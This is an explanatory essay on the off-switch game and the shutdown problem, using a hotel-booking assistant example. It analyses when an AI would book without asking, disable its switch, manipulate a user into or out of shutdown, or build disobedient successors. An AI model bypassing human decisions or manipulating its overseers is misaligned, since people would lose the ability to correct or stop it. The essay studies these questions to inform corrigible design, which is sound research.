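Suppose Rob is more confident, and thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40. If Rob asks, there is a 90 percent chance that Alice approves, and the bookings she approves are worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob still does better by asking, but Δ has fallen from 8 to 0.5. The worst possible outcome is a quarter as bad as before, but the incentive to ask is sixteen times smaller, because a bad booking is now a quarter as likely and, on average, a quarter as harmful.

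The same calculation for other ranges gives:

| Rob's range for the booking | Book without asking | Ask first | Best alternative to asking | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −60 to 40 | −10 | 8 | Do nothing (0) | 8 |
| −50 to 50 | 0 | 12.5 | Either (0) | 12.5 |
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | Book (10) | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | Book (40) | 0.5 |
| 0 to 100 | 50 | 50 | Book (50) | 0 |

The incentive is strongest when Rob can't tell whether booking is better than doing nothing, and it disappears once Rob is sure that Alice will like the hotel. A wider range strengthens it. If Rob's range were −90 to 110, the average would still be 10, but Δ would be 20.25. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern when they modelled the robot's beliefs as a normal distribution, or bell curve. Δ rose with the spread of the curve and fell as its average moved away from zero in either direction.

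These examples ignore any inconvenience to Alice from answering Rob's question. If answering lowered her utility by one point, asking would be worth 17 in the original example, and Rob would still ask. In the more confident case, asking would be worth 39.5, and Rob would book the hotel without asking. Theorem 1 guarantees that Δ is positive, but a confident robot may gain so little from deferring that a minor inconvenience outweighs the gain.

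### The value of free information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their argument as "exactly analogous" to a theorem about the value of information, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967 and others had proved in similar forms before. Suppose an agent has to choose between several actions and can first find out, for free, which of several possibilities is true. Good proved that finding out never lowers its expected utility:

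Σ p(E) × max E[f given E] ≥ max E[f]

Here E stands for each thing the agent might learn, p(E) is its probability, and f is an action. The left side is the expected utility of learning first and then taking the best action. The right side is the expected utility of taking the action that looks best now.

The inequality holds because the agent can still take f\*, the action that looks best now, after learning E, so the best action given E is at least as good as f\* given E. Averaged over everything the agent might learn, the expected utility of the best action is therefore at least the original expected utility of f\*. The agent gains if at least one possible answer would lead it to do something better than f\*.

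In the off-switch game, the robot can infer from a rational human's decision whether U_a is negative. If Rob could learn this about the hotel and then decide for itself, it would book when Alice liked the hotel and do nothing when she didn't, which is also worth 18. So Rob loses nothing by handing over the decision, because Alice makes the choice that Rob would make if it knew what she knows. Russell (2017) drew the same comparison in workshop slides, which summarized the approach as "robot isn't given an objective!"

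Neth points out that Good's theorem depends on assumptions that a real machine may not meet. One is that the agent maximizes expected utility. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may turn down free information because it might be misleading. Another is that the agent is certain it will update its probabilities correctly. Doing so exactly is computationally intractable in general, and a sensible machine would allow for errors in its own updating. Neth argues that even the slightest such doubt makes it rational to refuse free information in some situations.

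These objections are weaker against Theorem 1 than against the general claim that machines will value learning. In the one-round game with a rational human, deferring yields at least as much utility as either alternative for every possible value of U_a. An agent that chooses by its worst case would therefore also defer, provided it rejects any option that another matches in every case and beats in some. The robot doesn't have to update its beliefs correctly either, because the human makes the final decision. The objections matter more when the human's answer may be misleading, or when the robot has to decide how to act on it.

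Good also assumed that learning doesn't change the agent's options or its utilities. Neth notes that Rob's proposal might change what Alice wants, and that Rob could have an incentive to make her preferences easier to satisfy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left manipulation to later work. They expected the connection with the value of information to remove any incentive to mislead the human about her preferences, but did not prove it.

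### A robot that is certain

Corollary 1 covers a robot that is sure what the action is worth. Suppose it is certain that U_a equals some number u, and that the human lets it go ahead with probability π. Deferring is then worth π × u, and there are two cases:

- If u is positive, the best alternative is to act, which is worth u. So Δ = πu − u = −u(1 − π), which is negative unless π is 1.
- If u is negative, the best alternative is to switch off, which is worth 0. So Δ = πu, which is negative unless π is 0.

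If u is zero, all three moves are worth the same. Otherwise, deferring is optimal only if the human is rational, which in this game means she is certain to make the right decision. The 2017 paper pairs the two formulas for Δ with the wrong cases, which would imply that deferring never leaves a robot that is certain of u worse off. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), pairs them correctly.

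Suppose Rob is certain the hotel is worth 50 to Alice, but thinks there is a 2 percent chance she will reject it by mistake. Asking is worth 0.98 × 50 = 49, so Δ is −1 and Rob books the hotel without asking. If Rob is certain she would never make this mistake, Δ is zero and Rob is indifferent, so even the slightest inconvenience would stop it from asking.

A conventional machine with a fixed goal has no reason to defer to the human in the off-switch game, which doesn't surprise Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. A robot that knows exactly what the human wants, and is as capable as she is, can't improve its decision by consulting her. If it thinks she might decide wrongly, it should prevent the mistake. That is good behavior if the robot's certainty is justified, but a robot that is certain of the wrong goal would do the same.

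The theorem and the corollary show that the robot will defer only if it is unsure what the human wants and expects her to be good at choosing it. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described the second condition as a correlation between the robot being switched off and having been about to do something worse than nothing. A robot that is uncertain enough will defer even to a human who sometimes makes mistakes, and the paper's second theorem works out how much uncertainty that requires.

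### What extra uncertainty costs

Uncertainty strengthens the robot's incentive to defer, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue against making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want can't do anything useful for them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the problem with a designer who programs a robot for an unknown customer. The designer knows from market research how much customers in general value an action, and each customer can give the robot a rough indication of how much she values it herself. Bayes' rule determines how uncertain the robot should be after combining the two. The designer can make the robot more uncertain than that by programming it to treat the indications as less reliable than they are. When they varied the robot's uncertainty, its incentive to defer, Δ, kept rising with it. But the robot produced the most value when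 its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian answer, and more uncertainty than that made it less useful even though it had a stronger incentive to defer.

If the robot had only one possible action and the human never made mistakes, extra uncertainty would do no harm, since the robot would ask and she would decide correctly. The harm is easiest to see when the robot has to choose what to propose. Suppose Rob can propose either of two hotels, and every customer values the city hotel at 20. The values customers place on the seaside hotel follow a bell curve with an average of 10 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20. Alice, a customer, roughly indicates that the seaside hotel is worth 40 to her, and the errors in such indications also have a standard deviation of 20. Since the two sources are equally reliable, Rob should estimate its value to her as 25, halfway between 10 and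 40. That is more than 20, so Rob proposes the seaside hotel.

Now suppose the designer programs Rob to believe that the errors have three times their real variance. Rob moves only a quarter of the way towards Alice's indication and estimates that the seaside hotel is worth 17.5. Its incentive to ask before booking that hotel rises from about 0.2 to about 1.4, as the designer intended. But even allowing for Alice's right to refuse, Rob expects only 18.9 from proposing the seaside hotel, so it proposes the city hotel. Alice can reject that proposal, but she can't use an off switch to ask for the seaside hotel.

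Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss grew with the number of actions the robot could choose from. Each additional option gives a robot that underrates its evidence another chance to propose the wrong action. They concluded that incentives for human oversight will probably be harder to create as AI systems face more complex decisions. A designer should give the robot an accurate estimate of its own uncertainty, because an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

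### Why start from uncertainty

Russell builds on this result in *Human Compatible*, which proposes replacing what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify an objective and the machine pursues it. He restates the book's three principles, all of which the off-switch game applies, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*:

1. The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences.
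2. The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behavior is the ultimate source of information about them.

Russell argues that the standard model applies a definition of human intelligence to machines without good reason. It makes sense to call people intelligent when they achieve their own objectives, because they are entitled to pursue them. Machines have no such entitlement, and people outside a laboratory can rarely specify what they want completely and correctly. He compares the situation to stories in which a genie grants three wishes and the third is always to undo the first two. A capable machine with a fixed objective may not let people undo what they asked for.

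Social media is a smaller-scale example of the problem. Russell argues that an algorithm told to maximize clicks will learn to change people so that their clicks are easier to predict, even though nobody asked it to. Under his principles, a click would be one piece of evidence about what people want, and a complaint or a decision to turn the system off would be another. The machine would keep receiving such evidence while it ran, instead of depending on what its designers wrote down beforehand.

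Russell also thinks AI researchers have treated uncertainty inconsistently. In the 1980s they accepted that a machine can't be sure about the state of the world or the effects of its actions, but most kept assuming that it knows its objective perfectly. That assumption may be appropriate for a puzzle or a board game, but a system that recommends medical treatments doesn't initially know what a particular patient, family or hospital wants, and Russell sees no reason to design it as though it did.

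The new model reduces to the standard one when designers can specify an objective completely, because the machine then has nothing left to learn about it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise present their approach as a generalization of the classical theory of rational agents. The theory is further along than the practice. Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP that designing current systems as solutions to assistance games would not meaningfully reduce existential risk by itself, because existing methods can't track uncertainty about goals well enough for a machine capable of posing such a risk. He saw this as a reason to invest heavily in better methods.

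In a passage of *Human Compatible* that Neth quotes, Russell calls the off switch "really the core of the problem of control for intelligent systems". He reasons that if people can switch a machine off, they may be able to control it in other ways too.

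## Which assumptions the off-switch game changed

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their game as "similar in spirit" to the shutdown problem of Soares and colleagues. They say the robot is willing to leave its switch alone because it is uncertain about its goal. But the two models also differ in how the human decides, how often the machine moves and what it can do, so uncertainty may not be the whole explanation.

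Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, list indifference and uncertainty as separate answers to the corrigibility problem. Two cruder answers on their list are to keep the agent from ever learning that people can switch it off, or to make it want to be off. They describe the uncertainty approach as assuming that the agent is unsure about its utility function and believes that humans know that function.

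### The models side by side

| | Shutdown problem (2015) | Off-switch game (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent maximizes | A combination of U_N, the programmers' untrusted first attempt at a goal, and U_S, which rewards shutting down | The human's own utility |
| Whether it knows its goal | Yes | No, it has only probabilities for U_a, the value of its action to the human |
| What a press means to it | U_S now applies instead of U_N | The action was probably worse for the human than nothing |
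| How the human chooses | With some probability that depends on the agent's first action | By comparing the action with nothing, perhaps with errors |
| Steps | The agent acts, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and acts again | The robot moves once, and the human decides if the robot has deferred |
| Can it build successors? | Yes | No |
| Can it manipulate people? | Yes | No |

The 2015 model doesn't include the programmers' reasons for pressing the button. A press can coincide with other events, such as a coin landing tails, but it can't show the agent that its utility function is wrong, because the agent takes that function as given. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* describes MIRI's button as a last resort for when the machine has already seen and refused a suggestion from its programmers. In the off-switch game, the human's decision about the switch is the only evidence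 the robot gets once play begins.

Carey and Everitt had to extend both models to cover them in one framework. They added the human's utility, which the 2015 model doesn't represent. They also let the agent choose its actions freely before and after the human's request, and let the human follow any rule for making that request. The off-switch game restricts both the agent's choices and the human's rule.

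*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) points out further assumptions in the game. Both players know the rules. An action that the human approves is worth as much as one the robot takes without asking, so asking doesn't reduce its value. The human also knows everything that the robot knows. The paper calls this last assumption a major limitation, since the shutdown problem is most worrying for machines that know things people don't. Soares and colleagues didn't need these assumptions about the human because they didn't try to derive anything from her reasons.

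### A human decision and a random one

Before proving their theorems, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider what would happen if the human were just another part of the robot's environment. They replace her with a chance event that lets the robot go ahead with a fixed probability, p, whatever the action is worth. Deferring is then worth:

p × U_a + (1 − p) × 0 = pU_a

If U_a is positive, the robot can get all of it by acting, and if U_a is negative, the robot can get 0 by switching itself off, so deferring is never better than the best of those two moves. This holds even when the robot is uncertain about U_a, because the chance event is unrelated to U_a and the robot can make the same comparison using U_a's average.

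In the hotel example, the value of asking depends on whether Alice's preferences determine the answer. Rob, the AI assistant, thinks the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to Alice, with an average of 10. Suppose a random device answers Rob instead of Alice and approves 60 percent of proposals. Asking is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, less than the 10 Rob expects from booking directly, so he books the hotel without asking. If Alice answers, she also approves 60 percent of the time, but asking is worth 18. Rob's uncertainty and the approval rate are the same in both cases.

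The difference of 12 comes from which bookings go ahead. Bookings Alice would like contribute 0.6 × 30 = 18 to Rob's average, and bookings she would regret contribute 0.4 × −20 = −8. The device lets through 60 percent of each kind, which gives 10.8 − 4.8 = 6. Alice lets through every booking she would like and none she would regret, which gives 18.

Statisticians call this 12 the covariance of approval and value, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. For any way of deciding:

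value of deferring = chance of approval × average value + covariance

With the random device, the covariance is zero. It is also zero if Rob is certain what the hotel is worth, because a fixed number can't rise or fall with anything. So there is no gain unless the robot is uncertain and the human is informed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly split the incentive to defer into two parts when the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve. One part is the loss the robot would expect if the switch were pressed at random, and the other is the gain from the link between the human's decision and the value of the action. For Rob, the loss is 4 and the gain is 12, which gives the incentive of 8 from the original example.

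The robot's uncertainty can be about the world instead of the human's preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that knew the human's utility function exactly might still lack some key fact and choose an action that she knows to be disastrous. For example, Rob might know exactly how much Alice dislikes noise but not know that the hotel is next to a building site. If Alice knows about the site, her refusal is as useful to Rob as it would be if Rob were unsure about her tastes.

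### The comparison with utility indifference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their chance version "analogous to the indifference results" in the 2015 paper. They point out that deferring ties with at least one of the other moves when p is 1, p is 0 or U_a is 0. But a robot that is indifferent between deferring and one alternative may still prefer the other alternative. If the device refuses every proposal and the hotel is worth 10 on average, asking is worth 0, the same as doing nothing, so Rob will book the hotel without asking. Asking ties with the best alternative only if the device always approves actions that Rob would take anyway, if it always refuses those that Rob would avoid anyway, or if the action is worth exactly zero on average.

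The designer creates MIRI's indifference with a compensating term, so it doesn't depend on coincidences like these. The equivalent for Rob would be a credit of 10 whenever the device refuses a booking. Asking would then be worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 10, the same as booking, and would still be worth 10 if the device approved 5 or 95 percent of proposals.

The chance version has no such term. Its payoff for being off is always 0, so it is closer to the fixed shutdown payoff that Soares and colleagues tried first. As in that design, Rob's choice depends on how the payoff compares with the alternative. If the booking is worth 10 on average, Rob bypasses the device. If it is worth −10, Rob doesn't ask and does nothing, because asking would be worth −6. The chance version resembles indifference only in a weaker sense. In both cases, a press carries no information about how well the agent is pursuing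 its goal, so the agent can't gain from it as Rob gains from Alice's refusal.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also summarize MIRI's result slightly inaccurately. They write that a robot can "at best" have no preference between shutting itself down and disabling the switch. The agent Soares and colleagues describe is indifferent to whether someone presses the button, but not between its own actions. If disabling the button would lower its U_N score from 10 to 9, it strictly prefers to leave the button alone. Once someone presses the button, it strictly prefers to shut down. It can also strictly prefer the wrong action, since it would take the button apart if reusing the parts raised its U_N score to 10.1.

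"At best" also suggests a limit that Soares and colleagues hadn't proved, since they examined one method in detail and left the problem open. Hudson later proposed a method that goes further than indifference by adding a small bonus for accepting corrections. The agent earns the bonus when it chooses to accept, whether or not anyone then requests a change, so it gains nothing by provoking a request. Nayebi rewards deference more directly in a version of the off-switch game, scoring it at +1 and the other two moves at −1, and giving this score more weight than any other. Both agents have a positive incentive to accept human control, and unlike the Berkeley robot's incentive, neither depends on learning anything from the human's decision.

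### The five desiderata in the off-switch game

Carey and Everitt write that in some toy problems the assistance-game approach meets all the criteria in MIRI's definition of corrigibility, and they cite the off-switch game. The game meets them at most in the sense that the robot never violates them, since some of the criteria concern things that no robot in the game could do. The five desiderata for the shutdown problem apply to the game just as unevenly.

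Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot has no incentive to prevent a press, provided the human is rational. Their central result is stronger than the 2015 desideratum requires, since an uncertain robot prefers to leave the switch working. But the proof covers only one way of preventing a press. Disabling the switch and taking the action are a single move in the game, so the robot can't disable the switch as a precaution and decide later what to do.

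"The Off-Switch Game" also proves part of MIRI's requirement that the agent not cause its shutdown button to be pressed. If the action might be good and the human is rational, the robot does better by proposing it than by switching itself off. The robot in the game can't alarm the human or misbehave to provoke her, so the theorem doesn't rule out incentives to do so in a richer setting. Even within the game, if the robot is sure that its action would be harmful, switching itself off is as good as proposing the action, and better if the human might approve it by mistake. This violates the requirement as MIRI wrote it, but it seems harmless here because the robot has no other action to propose.

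In the off-switch game, shutdown is built into the rules. If the robot defers and the human presses the switch, the payoff is 0 and the game ends, so the robot can't resist. MIRI's agent can still act after its button is pressed and could carry on working, which is why Soares and colleagues had to prove that it would choose to shut down.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, dropped this rule. In their model, the human gives an order and the robot then decides whether to follow it. Suppose Rob could overrule a refusal in the same way. If Alice is rational, her refusal means that the booking is worth −20 to her on average, so Rob has no reason to overrule it. If the refusal comes from the random device, Rob still values the booking at 10 and goes ahead. Milli and colleagues prove that in their repeated game, the best possible robot follows every order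 if and only if the human is rational. The rule against resisting therefore makes no difference to the Berkeley robot under the assumptions of its main theorem, but it can matter once the human makes mistakes.

The off-switch game has no U_N, so it has no direct counterpart to the requirement that the agent otherwise maximize U_N. Soares and colleagues included that requirement to keep the agent useful, and the Berkeley robot is useful because it carries out any action the human allows. But U_N was also the part of the 2015 model that could be wrong, which is why the programmers needed a button. The Berkeley robot has no mistaken goal to correct, because it pursues the human's own utility and lacks only information about what that utility is.

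The game leaves out successors. Nayebi notes that a single-step game can't test whether an agent builds obedient ones, and postpones the question to a longer game. Carey and Everitt treat the agent's decision to obey and the actual shutdown as separate events, so in their framework an agent that has handed its work to a disobedient successor can obey the human and still fail to shut down. The Berkeley argument might extend to this case, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't prove it. A robot that expects Alice's refusals to improve the outcome has a reason, which an agent with MIRI's correction lacks, to build successors that respect them.

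MIRI's broader definition of corrigibility also requires an agent to avoid manipulating its programmers and to repair broken safety measures. In the off-switch game, the switch always works and the human always understands what the robot is proposing. To study honesty, Nayebi had to let the robot send messages. He also added a score for keeping the switch usable.

Carey and Everitt use a chatbot to show why manipulation matters even if a machine serves the user's interests. The chatbot can distort the user's request to continue or shut down, and can then obey the request or do the reverse. Under a policy of manipulating the user and then reversing the request, the chatbot shuts down whenever the user would really want it to, a property Carey and Everitt call shutdown alignment. They contrast it with shutdown instructability, which requires an agent to obey, to make sure that the human asks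 for shutdown when it is needed, and to remain safe to switch off. If the user only wanted the chatbot to do as it was told, the manipulative policy would score −1 and shutting down would score 0.

They conclude that assistance games aim at shutdown alignment. Uncertainty narrows the gap between the two properties. Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-aligned agent must keep the human properly informed and follow the shutdown requests it receives, under four conditions:

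- the agent doesn't simply shut down every time;
- its own decision settles whether it shuts down;
- it can't rule out that shutdown is better when the human requests it or may have overlooked the need for it;
- shutting down does no harm on average.

The off-switch game can't separate the two properties, because its robot has no way to influence the human and no chance to disobey her.

### A robot already aimed at the human's utility

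Rob defers because Alice's approval covaries with whatever Rob is maximizing. In the off-switch game, Rob is designed to maximize Alice's utility, so her decisions are bound to be relevant. Hudson objects that giving a machine this goal is a difficult open problem.

Suppose Rob's designers mistakenly give Rob 10 points for every booking, whether or not Alice likes the hotel. Alice is as well informed as before and still approves 60 percent of proposals. Asking her is now worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 to Rob, the same as with the random device, while booking without asking is worth 10, so Rob doesn't ask. Making Rob uncertain about Alice's tastes wouldn't help, because her tastes don't affect its score.

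Soares and colleagues start from a machine like this one, with a goal that its programmers wrote and may have got wrong. Their correction doesn't require the goal to have anything to do with Alice. If Rob also scored 10 whenever she refused a booking, Rob would expect to score 10 by asking, the same as by booking without her consent. If bypassing her then lowered the score at all, Rob would ask.

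## When the human makes mistakes

The proof that an uncertain robot gains by deferring assumes that the human never misjudges a proposal, but people sometimes do. A robot with a correct model has sensible probabilities for U_a, the value of its action to the human, and knows how often she makes mistakes. It may still do better to act without asking her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt that it should drive there safely. If something went wrong with its driving, the toddler would struggle to understand the problem, let alone respond sensibly. They conclude that it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. The argument depends on the toddler's limited reasoning, so it wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

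### The noisily rational human

Most people are better judges than a toddler and worse than the human in the original theorem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model them as noisily rational, which means that they usually choose the better option and make fewer errors when more is at stake. The probability that a noisily rational human lets the robot go ahead with an action worth U to her is:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

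The number β (beta) measures how error-prone the human is, in the same units as utility. If β is close to 0, she is almost perfectly rational, and if it is very large, her choices are close to random. Suppose Alice, the owner of the hotel-booking assistant Rob, has a β of 10. She rejects a hotel worth 25 to her about 8 percent of the time, and approves one worth −25 equally often. She wrongly rejects a hotel worth 2 about 45 percent of the time, and one worth 50 less than 1 percent of the time.

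### How much uncertainty makes up for her errors

Theorem 2 of the 2017 paper calculates the incentive to defer, Δ, for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with average μ (mu) and variance σ² (sigma squared). Deferring is worth E[π(U) × U]. For a bell curve, a standard identity called Stein's lemma splits this into two parts:

E[π(U) × U] = μE[π] + σ²E[dπ/dU]

Here dπ/dU is how fast the chance of approval rises as the action gets better. The identity holds because a normal density p satisfies (U − μ)p = −σ² dp/dU, and integrating by parts moves the derivative from p to π. The term containing dπ/dU is the covariance of approval and value, which was zero when a random device answered Rob in Alice's place.

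To get Δ, subtract the value of the robot's best alternative:

- If μ is positive, the best alternative is to act, which is worth μ, so Δ = σ²E[dπ/dU] − μ(1 − E[π]).
- If μ is negative, the best alternative is to switch off, which is worth 0, so Δ = σ²E[dπ/dU] − |μ|E[π].

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine the two cases by defining C as the event that the human corrects the robot, meaning that she overrides what it would have done on its own. If μ is positive, the robot would have acted, so she corrects it by pressing the switch, with probability 1 − E[π]. If μ is negative, it would have stayed off, so she corrects it by letting it go ahead, with probability E[π]. Either way:

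Δ = σ²E[dπ/dU] − |μ|Pr(C)

The formula in the theorem is correct, but the printed proof swaps the signs of μ in its two cases. Taken literally, the proof would imply that Δ is positive for every noisily rational human.

As in the comparison with a random device, |μ|Pr(C) is the expected loss if corrections came just as often but at random. The other term, σ²E[dπ/dU], is the gain from corrections not being random. It grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how sharply the human tells good actions from bad ones. The table gives both terms for a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30, roughly the spread of Rob's beliefs in the hotel examples.

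| Average value of the hotel (μ) | Alice's β | Gain from her judgment | Loss if corrections were random | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 (rational) | 11.3 | 3.7 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.9 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 50 | 4.1 | 4.5 | −0.4 |
| 40 | 0 (rational) | 4.9 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 40 | 10 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 0.3 |

When the hotel is worth 10 on average, Rob stops asking only if Alice is a very poor judge. With a β of 50, she gets hotels worth 25 or −25 wrong 38 percent of the time. When the average is 40, a β of 10 is enough to remove most of Rob's incentive to ask.

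If μ is zero, there is no loss term, so the robot defers to any noisily rational human, however large her β. For any other μ, enough uncertainty makes deferring worthwhile. As σ shrinks towards zero, only the loss remains, as in the example of the car with the toddler. If the human is on average more likely to approve an action the worse it is for her, the gain is negative and the robot should never defer.

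### Errors of other kinds

Wängberg and colleagues object that bell curves and this formula for errors are often unnatural assumptions. In their version, the robot can have any beliefs about U_a, and the human picks the better option with some probability and the worse one otherwise. They treat her as a perfectly rational player whose utility function sometimes has its sign reversed, which lets them use standard game theory. The robot's best choice then depends on five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average value if it is good, its average harm if it is bad, and the chances that the human judges a good action and a bad action correctly.

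Their printed theorem gets the value of deferring slightly wrong. It multiplies the harm from bad actions by the chance that the human correctly rejects them, when it should use the chance that she mistakenly approves them, as the proof does. Their printed condition for acting without asking also contains an error, and no robot could ever meet it. Derived correctly, the condition is that the robot acts without asking if

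chance of a good action × chance she rejects it × average value

is greater than

chance of a bad action × chance she rejects it × average harm.

So the robot compares the good that the human's refusals would prevent with the harm they would prevent, and bypasses her if the good is greater.

### A 1.2 percent error rate

Neth uses the hotel example to show how small the errors can be. When Rob's range is −10 to 90, booking without asking is worth 40, and asking an Alice who never makes mistakes is worth 40.5. Now suppose her answer is wrong with probability ε, whether or not she would like the hotel. Hotels she would like are worth 45 on average and the others −5, so asking is worth:

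0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 + 0.1 × ε × (−5) = 40.5 − 41ε

This is more than 40 only if ε is below 0.5/41, or about 1.2 percent. If Alice answers wrongly more often than that, Rob books the hotel without asking.

Rob tolerates many more mistakes when it is less confident. If its range is −40 to 60, asking is worth 0.6 × (1 − ε) × 30 + 0.4 × ε × (−20) = 18 − 26ε, and booking without asking is worth 10. Rob then asks unless ε is above 8/26, or about 31 percent.

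| Rob's range for the booking | Book without asking | Ask first | Rob stops asking when ε exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 to 50 | 0 | 12.5 − 25ε | 50% |
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 − 26ε | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 − 41ε | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 − 49.01ε | 0.01% |

Neth expects some readers to find an error rate above 1 percent too pessimistic. He replies that at any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident robot will stop asking. In the last row, one wrong answer in 10,000 is enough to make the robot stop asking.

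The thresholds are this low partly because Alice is as likely to be wrong about a superb hotel as about a mediocre one. If she were noisily rational instead, Rob would keep asking over the range from −10 to 90 until her β reached about 6.6. She would then misjudge nearly 8 percent of the hotels Rob might propose, but mostly those that made little difference to her. Wängberg and colleagues' five numbers don't capture this effect, because the calculation multiplies the average error rate by the average value. If Alice's β is 5, asking is worth 40.2, so Rob should ask, but the five numbers give a value of 38.8, which implies that it shouldn't. They are sufficient only if her errors among good actions, and among bad ones, are unrelated to how much is at stake.

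Whether real errors are more like β or ε depends on their source. Neth's first example is a noisy channel, in which Rob mishears "yes" as "no". A bad microphone is no more reliable when the question is important. Engineers might fix that, but it would be harder to stop people from lying about what they want, sometimes to themselves, or from giving misleading answers for strategic reasons.

A designer could program Rob to assume that Alice's answers are always accurate. Neth doubts that this would work, because many tasks require a realistic picture of human psychology. He gives the example of Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often break them. A machine that never suspected anyone of misleading it would play badly, and he thinks companies would be unlikely to use it for anything critical.

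### Listening without obeying

"The Off-Switch Game" (2017) compares deferring to receiving free information, which never makes an expected utility maximizer worse off. But in Neth's example, Rob maximizes expected utility, updates correctly and refuses to defer. Neth's explanation is that deferring gives Rob information but also takes away an option, since Rob can't book the hotel after Alice refuses.

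Suppose the range is −10 to 90 and ε is 2 percent. A refusal then has a 15.5 percent chance of being a mistake. It lowers Rob's estimate of the hotel's value from 40 to about 2.8, which is still better than not booking. If Rob could decide for itself after hearing Alice, it would book regardless of what she said, for an expected value of 40. Deferring is worth only 39.7, because it commits Rob to accepting refusals that it doesn't find convincing.

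The same reasoning applies to any pattern of errors. The gain from deferring rather than acting equals the probability of a refusal times the expected harm of acting despite it. So a robot that would otherwise act defers only if a refusal would make it expect harm from acting. A refusal always does this in the original game because the human is rational.

### Refusing to listen

Neth's doubts about Good's theorem also mean that some machines would prefer not to learn the human's answer. For instance, a machine might follow risk-weighted expected utility theory, which can give extra weight to bad outcomes. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends this theory as a better description of many people's preferences. One version starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well.

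Suppose a hotel is equally likely to be worth 9 or −20 to Alice, and she answers wrongly 10 percent of the time. Asking has an expected utility of 0.45 × 9 − 0.05 × 20 = 3.05, so an ordinary Rob would ask. Under the risk-weighted rule, asking has a 95 percent chance of avoiding the loss and a 45 percent chance of a good booking, so asking is worth −20 + 0.95² × 20 + 0.45² × 9, or about −0.1. Doing nothing is worth 0, so the cautious Rob doesn't ask. If it heard Alice approve, it would value the booking at −20 + 0.9² × 29 = 3.5 and go ahead. It avoids asking because it foresees acting on her approval, which might be wrong.

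In this example, the cautious robot's refusal to ask is harmless because it leaves the robot off. The off-switch game gives being off a fixed value of 0, so caution makes staying off more attractive. Caution would be more worrying if doing nothing were also risky. Neth makes a similar argument about agents that use a range of probabilities when they lack the information to choose a single one, since disliking ambiguity can also lead them to avoid information. An anonymous referee suggested not building such agents. Neth agrees that this is reasonable but points out that many people are sensitive to risk and ambiguity and may want their machines to be too.

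A machine that doubts its own updating may also refuse to listen. Suppose Alice never makes mistakes, but there is a 2 percent chance that Rob will draw the opposite conclusion from her answer. The arithmetic is the same as if she had given the wrong answer, so with a range of −10 to 90, Rob does better by booking without listening. Neth thinks a sufficiently advanced machine would have such doubts even if computing power were no obstacle, because it would know it is a physical system that can fail. Approximate updating doesn't remove the computational obstacle, since it is also intractable in general.

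The two arguments apply to different versions of the game. If the rules carry out Alice's decision automatically, Rob doesn't have to interpret her answer, and the danger is that her answer is wrong. If Rob listens and then chooses, her errors can't make Rob expect to do worse by listening, provided Rob maximizes expected utility and trusts its own updating, but Rob may ignore her.

### Learning from comparisons, and options nobody can compare

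In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) criticize Wängberg and colleagues for treating an irrational human as someone who tries to minimize her own utility, and for leaving out how the robot learns what she wants. In their own game, the human first sends the robot a set of comparisons, such as which of two risotto recipes she prefers. The robot uses them to estimate her utility function, then decides whether to make a new recipe, keep her usual one or let her choose. She is boundedly rational because random noise affects her judgments, so she is most likely to choose wrongly between options she values almost equally.

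Their theorems confirm the 2017 results that, in this setting, deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and only an uncertain robot ever defers to a boundedly rational human. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its single best estimate never deferred. Robots that tracked their uncertainty made similar decisions to one another, even with fairly crude approximations. They conclude that designers shouldn't rely on neural networks that give a single prediction with no measure of confidence.

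The simulations partly answer the worry that exact updating is intractable, since approximate updating was much better than none. But Neth objects to the guarantee, which the simulations don't restore. The single-estimate robot's behavior also follows directly from the theorem.

People can also look error-prone when they aren't. Suppose Alice cares about both quiet and beaches. One hotel scores 8 for quiet and 2 for its beach, and another scores 3 and 8. If she weights the two equally, the beach hotel wins by 5.5 to 5. If she gives quiet 60 percent of the weight, the quiet hotel wins by 5.6 to 5. She may have no settled view about the weights, and then she can't rank the hotels. If Rob insists on an answer, she may choose one today and the other tomorrow.

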